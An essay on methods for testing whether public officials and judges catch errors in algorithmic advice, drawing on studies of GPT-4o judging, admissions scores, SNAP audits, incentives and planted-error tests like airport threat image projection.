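Whether a right answer exists depends on the question. For a factual question, such as whether a cited case exists, anyone with the right record can look up the answer. A rule-based question, such as whether a travel cost counts as a medical deduction, has an answer once experts agree on what the rule means. They may not fully agree, as happened with some requirements in the Los Angeles debt files. For a discretionary question, such as whether to release a defendant, the official chooses within legal limits, so two careful officials can reach different answers without either making a mistake.

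Detection and false-alarm rates work well for questions of fact. They work for questions about rules if an agency pays experts to write the answers, but not for questions of discretion. Many decisions contain all three. In a bail case, the defendant's record is a matter of fact, the law determines which convictions count, and the judge has discretion over release. An agency can split a decision into parts and score only the questions of fact and rules, as the guidelines for the debt files did.

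Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. The legal issue was whether a commander who had supported an army could be guilty of aiding its crimes without specifically directing his support towards them. Some judges received an earlier decision that favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that favoured reversing it. The researchers also varied whether the defendant had worked for reconciliation after the war or publicly ridiculed the tribunal, a difference they considered irrelevant to the legal issue.

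In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o each of the four versions of the same case 25 times. The model tended to follow the precedent, and whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference. Law students had responded similarly, but the judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

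The contrast was greatest when the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, and the judges did so about 40% of the time. Suppose the judges had received GPT-4o's answer as advice and still decided the same way. They would have rejected the advice about 60% of the time. That figure is their false-alarm rate if the precedent gives the right answer, and their detection rate if a good judge should depart from the precedent in such a case. Collecting more decisions would not settle which it is.

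Posner and Saran conclude that there is "no objective standard" for comparing the judges with GPT-4o, but they lean towards the judges because GPT-4o decided like students and few people think students make better judges. That argument assumes that experience improved the judges' decisions in this case, when it may only have made them more comfortable acting on sympathy. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so the judges could lawfully depart from it. The sample was small, averaging about eight judges per version. Newer models gave mixed results, and some responded to sympathy.

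Researchers can still measure one kind of error without knowing the right outcome. If the law makes a feature of the case irrelevant, changing only that feature should not change the decision. When the precedent favoured conviction, the judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction about 40% of the time and the unsympathetic defendant's every time. If sympathy was legally irrelevant, it wrongly influenced many of these decisions, whichever outcome was right.

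### A measure that needs no right answer

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, applied similar reasoning to algorithmic advice. Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores. Which score an official sees then depends on an arbitrary choice between models, and a decision should not depend heavily on that choice. The researchers call the extent to which it does *algorithmic sensitivity*:

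Algorithmic sensitivity = share of favourable decisions with the higher score − share of favourable decisions with the lower score

Researchers ran an experiment at a selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Two models, trained on slightly different years of past applications, scored each of 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10. The models' scores differed for 73.2% of them. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, but neither model was clearly better.

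Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the scores did not produce consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that the choice of model affected decisions.

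The data rule out an effect much above one percentage point, so admission did not depend strongly on the score. But an effect of one point is still possible, and applicants would care about it. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so one point would raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

Low sensitivity also doesn't show that officers were catching errors. They may have ignored the score, or used it while disregarding small differences, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which. If both models underrated the same applicants, officers could have followed that shared mistake without affecting the result. The university used the score only as a rough guide for allocating attention, so the finding may not apply to a tool with a default decision, like Allegheny County's mandatory label.

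The method suits discretionary decisions because it requires no agreement about who deserved admission, release or an investigation. An agency could use the method whenever it retrains a model. If the old and new versions are equally defensible, the agency could choose between them at random for a few months and compare the decisions.

### When there is no first judgment

The two-step design requires people to give a first answer before they see the advice, which officials rarely do. Allegheny County is a partial exception, because its call screeners recommend a decision before they run the tool. Researchers could compare that recommendation with the final decision, although a supervisor, not the screener, makes the final one.

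Studies usually instead include a group that decides without advice, as in the food-assistance and debt trials, or show judges a score in only some cases, as in Dane County and Utah. These comparisons measure the net effect of the advice, which is enough to decide whether to adopt a tool but not to train staff, who need to know which decisions the advice made worse.

Asking officials for a first answer in every file would take time, but an agency could ask for one in a random tenth of files. Comparing the final decisions in those files with those in the rest would also show how much giving a first answer changes the final decision.

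### Late and lopsided feedback

People can adjust to a tool's quality only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants to answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. Participants could then change their answers.

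When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants showed no sign of knowing which model was reliable. A useful office tool is much harder to judge than a model that is always wrong. If a tool is right 95% of the time, an official who gets feedback on 20 files has a 36% chance of seeing no errors.

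Public officials often get feedback on only some of their mistakes. Because of the selective labels problem, judges can learn about mistaken releases but not about needless detention, which could make them stricter whether or not the score is accurate. In Michigan, few of the people falsely accused of fraud appealed, so investigators who relied on appeals for feedback would have missed most of their mistakes.

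Random audits can provide more balanced feedback. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the official quality-control samples in the US food-assistance programme. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and gather new information about their circumstances. They count a payment as an error if it was wrong by more than a set amount ($56 in the 2024 fiscal year). They also record where and why each error arose, for example because a caseworker entered wages incorrectly.

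Because the sample is random, it includes people who would never complain. The interviews can also reveal facts missing from the file, such as an undisclosed job. But the audits assess only the payment, not the software's advice, so to calculate detection and false-alarm rates, a state would also have to record what the software recommended in each sampled case and what the caseworker did. It could then send the results to the caseworkers, including the cases they got right.

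From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more in these audits will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. This gives states a stronger reason to prevent errors, but also to find fewer of them, since their own auditors review the cases.

### What the reviewer stands to gain or lose

Experimenters often pay participants for right answers. An official usually earns the same salary either way, and the decision subject bears most of the cost of a mistake. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that over-reliance can be a rational response to such incentives. In their model, a person accepts advice without working out the answer if:

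System's chance of being right ≥ person's own chance of being right − (effort of deciding independently ÷ personal stake in being right)

Suppose an official who checks a file is right 90% of the time, while the system is right 80% of the time. If being right instead of wrong matters five times as much to the official as avoiding the effort of checking, the official will check only when doing so raises the chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. The official will therefore accept any advice that is at least 70% likely to be right, including the system's, even though checking would give better decisions. The claimant's interests affect this calculation only to the extent that the official cares about them.

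The researchers tested bonuses for independent work with 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. The other two earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen to solve that image themselves. One of these groups could earn a 3-pence bonus on any image, and the other could earn a 6-pence bonus, but only on images where the system was unsure.

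| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the system was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted without an attempt to solve | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image greatly reduced reliance but slightly lowered accuracy. Some participants gamed it by choosing to solve an image and then entering the system's answer. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one point, but participants completed fewer images, so they probably got fewer right in total (about 15, compared with 16 without a bonus). An agency with a backlog might not consider the targeted bonus an improvement.

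Cash bonuses would be hard to fit into fixed civil service salaries, and they would threaten judges' impartiality. It is simpler for an agency to make checking easier, for example by showing the date of an employer's record or quoting the page that supports a recommendation. The agency can also count checking as work when it sets targets.

Officials may also worry about how their decisions look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations and offered the best performers a better-paid second job. When an evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This happened even though they knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be in the second job.

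The Polish clerks, by contrast, feared trouble if they overrode a result. Visibility can therefore make people more or less likely to follow advice, depending on what they think their supervisors want. If a regulator treats near-total agreement with the advice as a warning sign, officials may override some good advice to look independent. An agency could avoid this by assessing staff on audited files and giving credit both for catching wrong advice and for accepting right advice.

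### Several people, one decision

Researchers can't use experiments on people working alone to predict how many errors will get past a series of reviewers. In Allegheny County, a wrong score goes to a supervisor as well as a screener, and in court a false citation may go before a clerk, a judge and lawyers on both sides.

Reviewers who work under the same conditions may well miss the same errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a paper on people who look for rare abnormal blood cells, warns that people who see similarly few abnormal cells can share a bias. Adding reviewers may then not cancel out their errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which having two people search together for rare targets did not improve detection.

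An agency can measure how often two reviewers miss the same errors by giving them the same wrong advice separately. Suppose each catches 60 of 100 errors. If their misses are unrelated, they should catch about 84 between them. If they catch 65, the second reviewer has added only five. A different task for the second reviewer may then help, such as looking up every citation or deciding the case without seeing the advice.

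### Hearing people and giving reasons

In most experiments, a lucky guess counts as much as a careful decision. The law often requires more of officials. A *duty to hear* people means telling them about the case against them and letting them respond before the decision. A *duty to give reasons* means explaining a decision well enough for the person to understand it and a court to review it. For example, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required welfare agencies to offer a hearing before stopping someone's benefits, and to state the reasons for the decision.

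These duties can improve accuracy. In Michigan, new information from claimants led the agency to reverse many fraud findings. But the duties also protect people when a hearing would not change the result. Someone who committed fraud should still have a chance to answer the accusation, and a system that infers guilt from an unreturned questionnaire can deny them that chance even when the inference is correct.

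An agency should assess procedure separately from accuracy. An auditor can check whether the person affected received the evidence, had enough time to respond and got an answer to their main points. Reasons are harder to assess, because those an official writes down may not be what led to the decision. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their explanations, although it seems to have influenced them.

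Researchers can test an official's stated reason by changing a fact it relies on. If an official writes that a claim failed because a document was late, researchers could give comparable officials copies of the file in which the document arrived on time. If these officials reject the claim just as often as those who see the original file, the late document was probably not the real reason.

### Which method for which decision

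No single method works for all of these decisions, so an agency will usually need several.

| Method | What it measures | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Attitude towards the system | Anywhere, but not as evidence that people catch errors |
| Override log | How often reviewers depart from advice | Any office that records both advice and decisions |
| First answer, then advice | Whether advice corrects or spoils an individual answer | Facts and rules, if there is time for two decisions |
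| Random withholding of advice | Net effect of advice | Most decisions, if the agency can ethically withhold it |
| Random choice between two models | Whether arbitrary differences in scores affect decisions | Discretionary decisions with two equally defensible models |
| Cases that differ in one feature | Whether an irrelevant feature affects decisions | Discretionary decisions, usually with invented cases |
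| Expert review of a random sample | Errors in decisions and, with logged advice, detection and false-alarm rates | Facts and rules, if there are enough errors to count |
| Planted errors | Detection rate and, with confirmed right advice, false-alarm rate | Facts and rules, if the file contains the evidence |
| Observation at work | Why people follow or override advice | Any office, usually with few participants |

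### A test with planted errors

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to check oversight. An assessor can use a checklist, which might ask whether reviewers know they tend to trust AI too much. Researchers can also test whether reviewers notice and override wrong outputs.

The main difficulty with such tests is finding enough wrong outputs. If a system is wrong in 4% of files, experts would have to decide roughly 2,500 files again to find 100 errors. Airports have a similar problem because real weapons are extremely rare in passengers' bags, and many solve it by inserting images of weapons into the scans.

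At these airports, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the screen immediately shows whether the software planted it. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the planted item.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the planted items were not too easy. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. When a low score has consequences for the employee, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which would have taken about 160 to 320 tests every six months.

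Screeners who scored well on planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, but screeners found planted images more often than real items. Some planted images may be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a sample of images, and about a third looked unrealistic. Planted images are therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

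A benefits office could adapt the method as follows:

1. Experts choose closed files in which the evidence settles the answer, and independently agree on that answer.
2. They attach wrong recommendations to some files, copying mistakes the system has really made, and right recommendations to others.
3. The office mixes these files into reviewers' normal work in random order.
4. The software records each decision, the time it took and the documents the reviewer opened.
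5. The office makes sure that no decision on a test file takes effect, and tells reviewers their results afterwards.

The number of planted errors determines how precise the result is:

95% margin of error = 1.96 × √[detection rate × (1 − detection rate) ÷ number of planted errors]

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If they catch 12 of 20, the margin is about 21 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 400 planted errors.

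An office could reach 100 planted errors by giving 25 reviewers four each. That would estimate the detection rate for the whole office but reveal little about any one reviewer. The margin of error would also be somewhat wider if some reviewers were much better than others, because one person's four results are not fully independent.

The false-alarm rate comes from the files with correct recommendations. Buser and colleagues could not calculate this rate because their data did not separate mistaken alarms from justified rejections of ordinary bags.

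### How a test can change what it measures

Making half of the recommendations wrong would shorten the test, but it would probably also make reviewers look better than they are, because people often miss things that rarely appear. In the original experiment on this effect, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the share of targets missed from 7% to 30%.

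Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people become much more inclined to report that nothing is there (their criterion rises), but their ability to recognise a target (d') does not clearly change. The effect did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. A reviewer with a d' of 1.5 might therefore catch 77% of errors in a test where errors are common, but only 40% in an office where they are rare.

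The size of this effect in casework is uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may have inflated the average, and all of the studies involved searching images instead of reading files. Until someone tests the effect on case files, an agency should keep planted errors rare. If the system is already wrong in 4% of files, planting errors in even 4% would roughly double how often reviewers encounter one.

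Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people received feedback after every image, perhaps because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Prompt feedback can help people learn how good a tool is, but it can also make them less likely to report the tool's rare errors. An agency that mainly wants to measure how well people detect errors should wait until the end of the test to give results.

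In the experiments in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only training with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Planting errors may not be the best way to improve performance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

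Reviewers will also be more vigilant if they know that the office is planting errors. The airport system is partly intended to have this effect, but it means a one-month test may overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch. If the extra vigilance lasts, the office could make it part of normal work by testing continuously. It could also compare the results with an expert audit of files that reviewers decided before they knew about the test.

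### Live files and judges

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, already suggests something similar. *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one option for checking that human review is meaningful.

Planting wrong advice in a live file carries risks that the airport test largely avoids. An airport screener can recheck a bag within seconds. A benefits official who follows a planted recommendation might stop someone's income or phone them about an accusation the agency knows is false. Even if the agency cancels the decision in time, the test may have delayed the claim.

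Testing officials with planted advice is safer on closed files than on live ones, with names and dates changed so that reviewers don't recognise the cases. Alternatively, one official could review a copy of a live file with planted advice while another decides the real case, although this doubles the work. Neither method can fully test whether an official would contact the claimant, which is sometimes the only way to discover an error.

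If a court administrator tested a judge by secretly putting a false citation or wrong score into a pending case, the administrator would be interfering with a judicial decision, and the losing party would have good reason to challenge the result. Governments could also use the test results to pressure individual judges. A judge's results would be particularly misleading if the test treated discretionary decisions as errors.

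Courts could reduce these risks by letting judges run the tests themselves, using volunteers and closed cases. The planted errors should be easy for anyone to verify, such as a nonexistent case or a wrong date, and the court should publish only combined results. Judges have already volunteered for research on their decisions, including the 31 in the war crimes experiment. If 25 judges each reviewed four planted errors, a court could estimate how often its judges catch them, but four errors would be too few to score any one judge meaningfully.
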